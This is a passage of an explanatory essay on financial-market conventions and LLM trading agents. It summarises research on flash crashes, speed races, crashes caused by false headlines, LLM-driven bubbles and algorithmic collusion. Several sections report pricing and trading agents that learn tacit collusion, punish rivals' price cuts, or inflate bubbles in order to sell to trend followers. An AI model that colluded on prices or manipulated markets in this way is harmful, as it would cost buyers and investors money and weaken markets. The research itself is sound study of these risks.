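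Uncertainty about whether trades will be cancelled can drive buyers away. Suppose a firm buys a share at $15 during a panic and resells it at $35 as the price recovers. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, the firm has sold a share it does not own. If the price has since reached $40, the firm must buy a replacement at that price, so it loses $5 instead of making $20. A firm that fears this will not buy at $15, although purchases at low prices are what stop a crash. CME Group (2010) called for uniform cancellation standards set in advance and for an end to stub quotes. The SEC approved new cancellation procedures in September 2010, and an SEC (2014) order describes their purpose as setting clear thresholds and leaving the exchanges less discretion.

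Under the same rule, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had to honour trades it had made by mistake. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation caused it to send millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved furthest. Knight lost more than $460 million on the rest and needed a rescue within days. Letting those trades stand protected the people who had dealt with Knight in good faith, and gave other firms a strong reason to test their software.

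### A levy on slow quotes

Fast traders can also make money from a convention that is working normally. Suppose a market maker offers a share at £10.00, and a jump in futures prices then makes it worth £10.01. Rivals race to buy at the stale price while the market maker races to withdraw the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so somebody wins even if everyone saw the jump at the same moment.

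Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange data that include the failed messages. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data comprise 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

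Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. Those six took 80% of the quotes traded in races but supplied only 42% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2, but together race profits came to about 0.5 basis points of the value of trading outside races, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Market makers have to widen their spreads to cover the losses they expect from races, so even investors who never take part in one pay more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and put the total at stake in the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is rougher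 than the London ones because it extrapolates from one exchange over one autumn.

There is some tension between this study and the one by Brogaard and colleagues, which credited fast firms with bringing information into prices. Those firms did so with orders that accepted other traders' quotes, as race winners do. A race winner moves the price in the right direction, but only a few millionths of a second before a loser would have, because the information is public. That gain in speed is of no use to a pension fund, though firms pay heavily for the microwave links and specialised hardware that make it possible.

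The firms that win races to trade on stale quotes exploit the convention that firms honour their quotes. They also depend on it, because a stale quote is worth racing for only if the exchange will hold its owner to it. Aquilina and colleagues favour frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them together at one price. A firm would gain nothing by arriving a few microseconds before its rivals, so it would have to compete on price.

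### Repairs and how they have worked

In 2010 the United States had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a steep fall, but they applied to the market as a whole and the flash crash did not trigger them. That June the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes when a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced these with price bands, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. Bands can prevent a sale at one cent, which is better than cancelling it afterward. An exchange rejects trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

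Pausing trading in a share also makes traders less willing to buy funds that own it, because they cannot be sure what those funds are worth. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold.

Short halts of the kind that preceded the recovery in 2010 remain in use. When American share futures fell sharply at the start of an overnight session in December 2018, the Chicago exchange imposed several ten-second pauses, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). It accepted orders that named a price and rejected orders to trade immediately at any available price. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said this prevented steeper falls, but it was judging its own safeguard, and nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise.

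Regulators also tried to stop bad orders before they reached the market. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to check orders against limits, but its effect depends on where brokers set those limits. Merrill Lynch disrupted trading at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014 because its limits were too high to catch mistakes, according to Markets Media's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares. The SEC fined the bank $12.5 million.

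Just before the market closed one day, a Merrill trader who was worried that part of an order was stuck entered a second order for 150,000 shares and told an algorithm to sell aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of the day, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*. The exchanges cancelled all trades at $87.56 or below. That cut-off was 3% below the earlier price, compared with 60% in 2010, so a much smaller share of the people who sold at distorted prices had to bear the loss.

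### What carries over to agents that reason in language

The difference between ordinary days and bad ones will probably matter for LLM agents too. Traders had years of evidence that algorithms narrowed spreads, but they could learn little from it about who would buy during a panic. A good record in calm markets would be equally weak evidence about how LLM traders would behave in one. It would be more useful to know how much they are prepared to hold when prices are falling, since that limited how much algorithms bought in 2010.

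Safeguards outside the trading program also remain useful, although the existing ones may need changing. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated markets in which LLM agents reacted to a false headline. The standard exchange pause was not triggered in any of 300 runs, but automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes.

Trading halts may be less effective if the agents are copies of one model. The five-second pause in 2010 gave different firms time to reach their own judgements, and some decided to buy. During a similar pause, copies that read the same news could all decide to sell.

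LLM agents will probably make different mistakes from earlier trading algorithms. The selling program in 2010 could not detect a crash because nobody had programmed it to check prices. An LLM agent with the same order might notice that buyers had disappeared and ask its principal whether to continue. That flexibility also makes its behaviour harder to predict. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast firms' behaviour on three ordinary days was a good guide to what they did in the crash. Bin Tareaf's benchmark showed that LLM agents can act differently when someone reorders the options in their instructions.

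Speed races are the part of this history that applies least to LLM agents. Current LLMs usually need at least a fraction of a second to reach a decision, which is far too slow to win a race that lasts millionths of a second. An LLM agent that posts quotes is more likely to lose money to faster traders than to profit from slower ones, unless it writes a faster program to trade on its behalf.

Most of the repairs also depended on exchanges that could see every order in their own markets, stop trading and reverse trades afterwards. Two agents that trade directly with each other have no exchange to do this. If they pay with a cryptocurrency whose transfers are final, nobody can reverse a mistaken trade unless whoever gained from it agrees.

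## Do traders built on language models steady prices or destabilise them?

LLM agents are too slow to win races to trade first, but they can read a company's accounts and the day's news and estimate the fundamental value of its shares, which is what they are worth given the income they will yield. If a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, an agent that notices can buy it, which pushes the price up towards $120.

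Agents that misjudge a share's value push its price the wrong way. Agents that run on the same few models and read the same news may all make the same mistake at once.

### Why a larger crowd may not help

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and colleagues split every order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the fundamental value and the price. The residual is the rest, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. Suppose an agent typically buys half a share for every dollar by which the price is too low. If the gap is $20 and the agent orders 13 shares, 10 are corrective and 3 are residual. The residual can be a sensible response, but it moves the price for reasons unrelated to the gap.

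In this framework the price moves by the average order, so only the average residual matters. Suppose there are *N* agents, each residual has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies), and any two residuals have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of the total is *N* variances of σ² plus *N*(*N* − 1) shared terms of ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

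[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* shrinks as agents join. The term ρσ² does not, so it sets a floor.

If ρ is 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.55σ² with 10 agents and 0.5005σ² with 1,000, compared with 0.1σ² and 0.001σ² if the residuals were independent. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of the average error. If one agent's typical error moves the price by $1, the average error of ten correlated agents typically moves it by 74 cents and that of a thousand by 71 cents, compared with 32 cents and 3 cents for independent agents. With ρ at 0.5, the variance is never lower than it would be with two independent traders, however many agents there are.

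### Do more capable models act more alike?

To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, price volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted its estimated usual response to the gap, and compared the residuals across all 21 pairs of models. The residuals were more alike in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether the same company had made both models had no clear effect.

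The floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model's residual, so the example with ρ at 0.5 is close to what they measured. Because this figure comes from comparing different models, a bank could not get below the floor by buying models from several companies.

The evidence is weaker than 21 pairs suggests, because each model belongs to six of them and one unusual model could affect six results. The residuals also include sound judgements, because Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to the gap. If the abler models all took sensible account of the analysts' opinions, their agreement would still count towards ρ. Averaging five answers also made the models look more alike by removing some of each model's randomness.

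### Accurate signals and false ones

The researchers then built a market with one asset, which traded for 100 rounds. The asset's value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Agents saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. All the agents in a run used the same model, and the researchers ran each setting five times.

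The average distance between price and value fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders. When all the traders were agents, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value. Noise traders do nothing to correct a price, so improving on them does not show that LLM agents would price shares better than professional investors.

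In another version, every agent read eight comments each round. Agents still steadied the price when the comments mixed good and bad news. But when all eight were claims that the estimate of value was 25–30% too high, with instructions to use a lower one, the average error with only agents trading rose to between five and seven times its level with only noise traders.

Suppose the value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that believed the comments would estimate the value at about 92 to 96 and sell a share it should buy. Only 54% of Haiku's orders, 68% of Gemini's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed.

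Each of these settings had only three runs. The agents had no second source to check and faced no better-informed traders, so nothing in the market could correct the error. They erred together mainly because they all read the same text, so this tests the effect of shared information more than the effect of similar models. Ross and colleagues also did not test whether the floor holds as the number of agents grows.

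### Can LLM traders create bubbles on their own?

Prices can leave their fundamental value without any false news. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested fifteen LLMs in a market that the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six participants forecast the next period's price, for 50 periods, and a formula turned their average forecast into the current price:

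price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest available on cash. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so a shared high forecast turns out to be nearly correct. Participants earned more the closer their forecasts came to the price, which made the task nearly a coordination game.

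Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the value, for at least three periods. The table compares the human groups with the five models that produced bubbles and two that did not. All prices are averages over repeated runs.

| Participants | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| **o3-mini** | 100% | 430 | 913 |
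| **OLMO-Think** | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| **o3** | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0% | 60 | 60 |

Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, but its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly. People's bubbles took about 16 periods to grow and 3 to lose half their height, while Qwen3-14B's took 7 and 9. The human figures come from only six groups.

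Saxena and colleagues think bubbles need moderately capable models, which can project a trend but do not settle on the fundamental value. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles stopped. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini recognised the published experiment when asked about it, which might help explain why they stayed near 60, although o3 also recognised it and produced a bubble every time.

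Models that avoided bubbles when trading with their own copies did not reliably prevent them in a mixed market. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs with six different models, although only two of the six had formed bubbles among their own copies. In some runs, the price stayed stable for 25 periods before rising sharply.

The steady models adjusted their forecasts to those of the other agents in the market. If five agents forecast 500 and one forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is about 409 and the agent that forecast 60 earns nothing. When the researchers placed Gemini 3 Flash among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began at 60 and then switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously and slowed the bubbles' growth.

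In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let agents buy and sell in an auction instead of only forecasting. Twenty copies of the same model traded a share for 20 periods. The share's fundamental value was always 14, and the agents' instructions stated this. Of the fourteen models tested, Llama 3.1 70B priced the share worst, followed by GPT-4o Mini, both with typical errors of more than 10. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Llama 3.1 70B, made almost no error.

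Ouyang and Sui compared their results with earlier experiments on people, but did not test people themselves. As in those experiments, prices tended to rise above the shares' underlying value and then fall back, and an excess of buy orders predicted a price rise. The agents also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, as human investors are known to do. During bubbles, the agents more often wrote in their plans about buying an overpriced share to sell it to someone else later.

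Adding a sentence or two to the agents' instructions could change the size of a bubble. In Ouyang and Sui's comparison, the price was about 17 with no addition, 22 when every agent was told to follow momentum, about 15 when they were told to pay more attention to value, and 14.1 when they were told to dwell on possible losses. A company that gives all its customers' agents the same instructions could therefore move prices without intending to.

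GPT-4o Mini, the one model that both teams tested, was among the worst in the auction but formed no bubbles in the forecasting market. A model's behaviour in one kind of market is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

### How many agents does it take to cause a crash?

Bubbles build over many periods, whereas a false report can make agents sell within minutes. Wang and Saxena measured how three recent models reacted to such reports before putting the models in a simulated market. Each agent held 300 shares and saw an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

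All three also sold everything after reading a version of a fake press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Their decisions differed when they read a false tweet that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions, while Luna nearly always held and wrote that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, often identifying it as the old hoax, but in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". Its caution apparently depended on recalling that event rather than on a general tendency to question similar claims.

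The simulated share was worth $100, and value traders bought whenever the price fell below that. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The false headline caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more.

The speed of selling affected the price more than the number of shares sold. An ordinary program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. When 400 agents sold slightly fewer shares in about four minutes, the price fell by 9.6%, because value traders could not buy fast enough. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold at low prices, and their owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

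The DeepSeek agents also tended to sell after the price had fallen and they were losing money, so they could deepen a fall that someone else had started. The table shows the largest fall in price for 400 of these agents, averaged over 50 runs. The large sale imitates the flash crash of 2010.

| | False headline | Moderate sale by others | Large sale by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No agents** | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
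| **Agents without safeguards** | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| **Agents need a second source for news** | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| **Agents have loss and position limits** | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| **Agents' orders freeze after a sharp fall** | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

A second source helped only against false news. The freeze worked best overall because it reacted to the price without waiting for an LLM. Exchanges' standard pause missed the headline crashes because it compares the price with a five-minute average, and the selling was so slow that the average fell too.

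The loss limits worked by stopping an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop orders set at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led the price to fall by more than half.

Mixing models and varying the timing of decisions helped less than these safeguards. With all three models in the market, 200 agents still crashed it in 92% of headline runs. When each agent decided at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Faster decisions made matters worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute, the large sale caused a 36% fall.

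These numbers depend on how many buyers the market has. In markets up to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed to cause a crash rose roughly in proportion to depth. The value traders also followed a fixed rule, whereas real investors might rush in to buy at a discount or stay away.

### When the risk rules are alike

Wang and Saxena's agents sold a single share, whereas Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled automated wealth management, in which agents invest many clients' savings in 20 shares. Each agent decides which shares to favour and then applies risk rules. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% of agents halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

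The agents are simple programs, not LLMs, but Kohli based the correlation between their views partly on the floor that Ross and colleagues measured. One company accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use, so in the model, however many clients there were, their views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over countless providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

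Kohli measured how far the agents lowered the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Dividing clients equally among ten AI providers did not change this figure. Varying the settings of the risk rules reduced it by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both changes with a cap on the agents' total daily trading during surges reduced the figure by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

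An agent that prefers one share to another buys the first and sells the second, so the overall market barely moves even if a million agents agree. An agent following a risk rule sells shares of every kind and keeps the cash. If a million agents apply that rule on the same day, the market falls and volatility rises, which can trigger more selling under the rule.

Having more providers reduced the market's fall when false information reached only one of them. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider was dominant, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached all of them, the number of providers hardly mattered.

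Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 crash, which was already about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, they reduced the drop by about 1.5 percentage points because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom.

The conclusion that risk rules matter more than views depends partly on Kohli's assumption that views mostly compare one share with another. Wang and Saxena's agents sold everything in response to a single headline. If alarming news about the whole economy had the same effect, shared views could cause the market-wide selling that Kohli attributes to risk rules.

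### Why the results differ

Traders that act alike don't necessarily destabilise prices. When Ross and colleagues' agents had an accurate estimate of the value, they all bought below it and sold above it, and because they agreed, the price moved towards that value faster. False comments changed their estimate, so the same way of trading pushed the price away from the true value.

True news can also destabilise a price if agents do not know how much it matters. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, bad news reduced a share's value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value because they sold everything instead of working out what the share was now worth. In the forecasting market, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash could work out the value but had no reason to forecast it while the other agents forecast something else.

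The simulations also differ in how orders move prices. In Ross and colleagues' market, the price responds to the average order, so doubling the number of agents does not double their effect. In Wang and Saxena's market, it responds to the total, so 300 agents have three times the effect of 100. The average is a better guide if the rest of the market grows along with the agents, and the total is better if agents multiply while the number of other buyers stays the same.

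Trading agents could make prices more accurate on most days but leave fewer buyers when many of them share an error. Investors would then still expect prices to carry information, but would be less confident that they could usually find a buyer.

### LLM agents in live markets

Some LLM agents already trade with real money. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, though this count doesn't measure how much the accounts hold or how often they trade. Saxena and colleagues cite a contest in which the company Nof1 gave six leading LLMs $10,000 each to trade in real markets, sums far too small to test their effect on prices. The Bank of England has warned that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, but Kohli notes that there is not yet any large-scale data on their trading.

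Most published evidence comes from research systems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 that tested an agent's trading decisions on past data, in simulations or live. Only 47 of the 80 reported trading costs, which can turn a frequent trader's apparent profit into a loss. Even if one agent reliably made a profit, that would not show what happens to prices when thousands of copies trade at once.

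Wang and Saxena also examined the released code of seven academic trading systems. None enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM, and none could send an order to a broker. A company that connected one of them to real accounts would have to build the limits itself.

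## Can AI agents profit from a convention without breaking it?

A small, steady loss usually does not drive investors out of a market, though a crash can. Firms that race to trade on stale quotes cost other investors about 50p on every £10,000 they trade, and those investors keep trading because having a market is worth far more to them. This kind of exploitation can last as long as the losing side does better by taking part than by leaving.

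### When the losing side stays

Suppose a lamp is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $4 to supply, including a normal return for the seller. Competition would push the price down to about $4, but the sellers keep it at $8. A buyer who refuses to pay can repair an old lamp instead, which is worth $1. The table lists the buyer's gain first and the seller's profit second.

| | Sellers charge $4 | Sellers charge $8 |
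|---|---|---|
| **Buyer buys a lamp** | 6, 0 | 2, 4 |
| **Buyer repairs the old lamp** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The high price costs the buyer $4, but the buyer still pays it because a gain of $2 is better than the $1 a repair is worth. If a repair were worth $3, the buyer would refuse to pay $8, and the sellers could charge no more than $7.

The sellers also have to resist undercutting one another. If two of them share 100 buyers a week at $8, each earns $200. One that cuts its price to $7.90 attracts all 100 buyers and earns $390, or $190 more. But if the rival responds with a price war that holds the price at $4 the following week, the first seller forgoes the $200 it would have earned and would have done better not to cut. With five sellers, each earns only $80 at the high price, so a cut gains $310 and the price war has to last four weeks to cancel that out. When firms keep prices up in this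 way without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

### Sellers that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that software could learn such threats by trial and error. Like some of the fund investors described earlier, their simulated sellers used Q-learning, but each seller kept a separate score for each price it could charge after each recent combination of prices. It could therefore learn to act differently after a price cut.

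After each round, the program moved the score of the price it had just charged towards

this round's profit + δ × (the best score available next round),

where δ is the weight on future profit. Let δ be 0.95 in the lamp market. If both sellers always charge $8, the score for that price settles at 200/(1 − 0.95), or 4,000. If a cut to $7.90 sets off a two-week price war before prices return to $8, the score for cutting settles at 390 + 0.95³ × 4,000, or about 3,820. A seller that occasionally tries a cut will find that it scores worse. A seller that keeps its price high after a rival's cut loses customers, so it can also learn to respond with a cut of its own.

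The sellers in the experiment settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

This pattern matters because high prices alone do not prove collusion. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms that could not remember past actions, and so could not punish anyone, restricted their output even more than algorithms with memory. The algorithms without memory may have failed to learn the most profitable strategy. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs by Calvano's team, sceptics suspected that all overpricing in simulations came from such failures and would disappear as AI improved.

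The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years.

German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins only by helping each station predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The finding therefore suggests that the programs affected one another, but it does not show what strategies they followed.

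### Language models as sellers

LLMs do not need long training in each new market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products against each other for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it past prices and its own sales, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was software.

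Each unit cost 1 to supply. The researchers' demand formula gave a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the agents charged an average of 1.69 in the last 50 rounds, and their profits were about 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the instructions instead repeated the goal of making a profit, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The average price hardly changed in another version where the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, although in theory this should make a price cut more tempting.

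The agents also wrote plans from round to round. Fish and colleagues rewound the games, replaced some of these plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that the agents then charged 0.039 more on average. Planning to avoid price wars therefore raised prices, but only by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and just 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. The researchers repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level.

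Fish and colleagues used mostly identical agents, but real competitors may differ in their software, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues tested whether such differences prevent collusion, first with a version of DeepSeek's R1 and then with GPT-5 Mini. The table shows how far the average price was above or below the competitive level.

| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pursue long-term profit** | +22% | +57% |
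| **One pursues short-term profit** | +10% | +36% |
| **One has less data on its rival's past prices** | +7% | +42% |
| **Both pursue long-term profit but must avoid collusion** | not tested | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between LLM agents is fragile. The DeepSeek results support this, but mismatched GPT-5 Mini sellers still raised prices more than identical DeepSeek sellers did. The GPT-5 Mini figures come from only five runs each. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when they gave two sellers different instructions. A difference in model size didn't protect buyers either. When a large DeepSeek model faced a smaller one, the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price, and the pair charged 21% above the competitive level.

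Increasing the number of identical DeepSeek sellers from three to five brought prices closer to the competitive level. Three sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more and never settled on a stable high price. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach a stable high price, which would be about six months at one price change a day.

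The instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to include it.

### Informed traders who hold back

Traders can also collude by buying less than they otherwise would. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $120, only two speculators know it, and every share they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If each chooses its best order given the other's, each buys about 6.7 shares, the price rises to $113.33, and each makes about $44. If they bought only 5 each, the price would stop at $110 and each would make $50. The people selling to them would get $3.33 less per share, and the price would reflect half of the news instead of two-thirds. But each speculator would be tempted to cheat, because it could make about $56 by buying 7.5 shares while the other bought 5.

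In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed speculators in a simulated market with reinforcement-learning algorithms. Without communicating, the algorithms often learned to hold back their trading. They did this in two ways, depending on how much random trading, or noise, the market had.

When there was little noise, the algorithms relied on price triggers. A speculator cannot see its rivals' orders, but in the example, a price well above $110 suggests that someone has bought too much. Each algorithm learned that if it pushed the price past a threshold, the others would trade aggressively and reduce everyone's profits. Heavy noise makes this threat unreliable because random orders can push the price past the threshold when nobody has cheated.

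When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning error. After a run of unlucky losses, they avoided aggressive trades that were profitable on average. The same hot stove effect made Q-learning investors abandon a sound fund. Each algorithm then benefited from the others' caution. At intermediate levels of noise, the algorithms did not collude. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026) calls the use of price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity".

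In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices less informative. Collusion by mistake is probably less durable, because a company with a better algorithm would have a reason to break the pattern. A speculator that starts buying 7.5 shares loses out if its rivals use a price trigger, but it can keep the extra profit if they are merely cautious.

### Profiting from investors who chase trends

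The same three economists then studied algorithms that plan ahead by predicting how today's trades will affect later prices. The market they studied, described in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), also contains investors who buy because a price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who bet on prices returning to fundamental value but have limited money to do so.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The planning speculators buy heavily at an average of $108. Trend followers respond to the rise by buying too, which pushes the price to $130, and the speculators sell to them at an average of $122, making $14 a share. When the price falls back to $110, a trend follower who paid $122 has lost $12 a share.

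Creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price reaches $130, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. The threat of punishment is also weak if no large bubble has formed, because there is little profit to take away. In the simulations, the algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate system of price triggers. When trend chasing was strong, they learned to create bubbles and then sell together, which made prices more volatile.

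AI agents could also be among the losers. If a broker told all its customers' agents to follow momentum, as Ouyang and Sui did in their auction, speculators who plan ahead would have a supply of buyers to sell to. This scheme would end if trend followers lost so often that they stopped chasing prices. But if most trends came from real news, trend followers could still gain overall and never stop.

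Goldstein considers such experiments credible because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in a laboratory or a real market. That is reasonable for simple learning algorithms, but some LLMs have recognised published market experiments. The results also depend on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one, especially in how much money arbitrageurs can bet against a bubble.

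### When people cannot read the market

A trend follower loses money by mistaking the speculators' buying for news. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI could make this kind of mistake much more common. Economic models usually assume that people may know different facts but share an understanding of the situation, and that this shared understanding is common knowledge. For example, two bond traders can disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates, but each knows the other is trying to predict the same decision.

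Brunnermeier contrasts this with asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can predict how people will react because they learn from human writing, but people may be unable to translate the agents' decision rules into terms they understand. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators thought was a mistake until they later saw its value.

Common knowledge would weaken if AI agents understood people better than people understood them. For example, the grocer who takes dollars might now deal with a wholesaler's AI agent. The grocer can see that the agent has always taken dollars, but can't tell what would make it stop, and can no longer reason about what it knows or what it expects grocers to do next week.

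A convention can sometimes work even when people cannot explain the behaviour they rely on. Brunnermeier points out that people used aspirin for seven decades before scientists explained how it worked, because its effects were stable. But an AI agent, unlike aspirin, can change its behaviour once people rely on it.

Prices would also become harder to interpret. If traders buy only on good news, others can infer from a price rise that the news is good. If some agents also buy to start a bubble, or for reasons nobody can follow, others can infer much less from the same rise. Brunnermeier expects human traders to become reluctant to buy when prices fall, and less sophisticated ones to leave or move to venues that exclude AI traders.

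AI agents that exploit a market can make it more fragile even while everyone still uses it. Suppose an exchange is worth 5*s* to each trader, where *s* is the share of traders who use it, and trading elsewhere is worth 1. Traders should stay as long as *s* is above 20%. If AI agents take 2 from each trader on the exchange, staying is worth 5*s* − 2, and *s* must be above 60%. When everyone uses the exchange, staying is still worth 3, so nobody leaves. But if a scare drives away half the traders, the rest should now leave too. Without the exploitation, those who left would have had reason to return.

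Brunnermeier describes asymmetric understanding as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. The asymmetry can also be temporary, as it was with AlphaGo's move.

Customers can benefit when sellers' agents fail to coordinate. When Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM seller with a Q-learning seller, the LLM held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning seller did not respond. Prices ended up only 2–8% above the competitive level.

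### Buyers can have agents too

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that agents could search more easily and know more about products, which would increase competition between sellers. In the lamp market, if only 10% of the rival's customers notice when a seller cuts its price to $7.90, the seller gains five customers and earns $14.50 more that week. If every customer has an agent that checks all prices, the same cut raises the seller's earnings that week by $190, so sellers are much more tempted to undercut one another.

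But sellers' agents can check prices just as quickly. If a rival matches a price cut within minutes, the first seller gains little before its profits fall. Buyers' agents would probably help most when they can obtain discounts that rival sellers cannot see. This fits Keppo and colleagues' results, in which prices were lower when one seller knew less about the other's past prices. Hadfield and Koh also warn that agents could be biased towards certain marketplaces and so might overlook a better offer elsewhere.

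### Why the law fits these cases poorly

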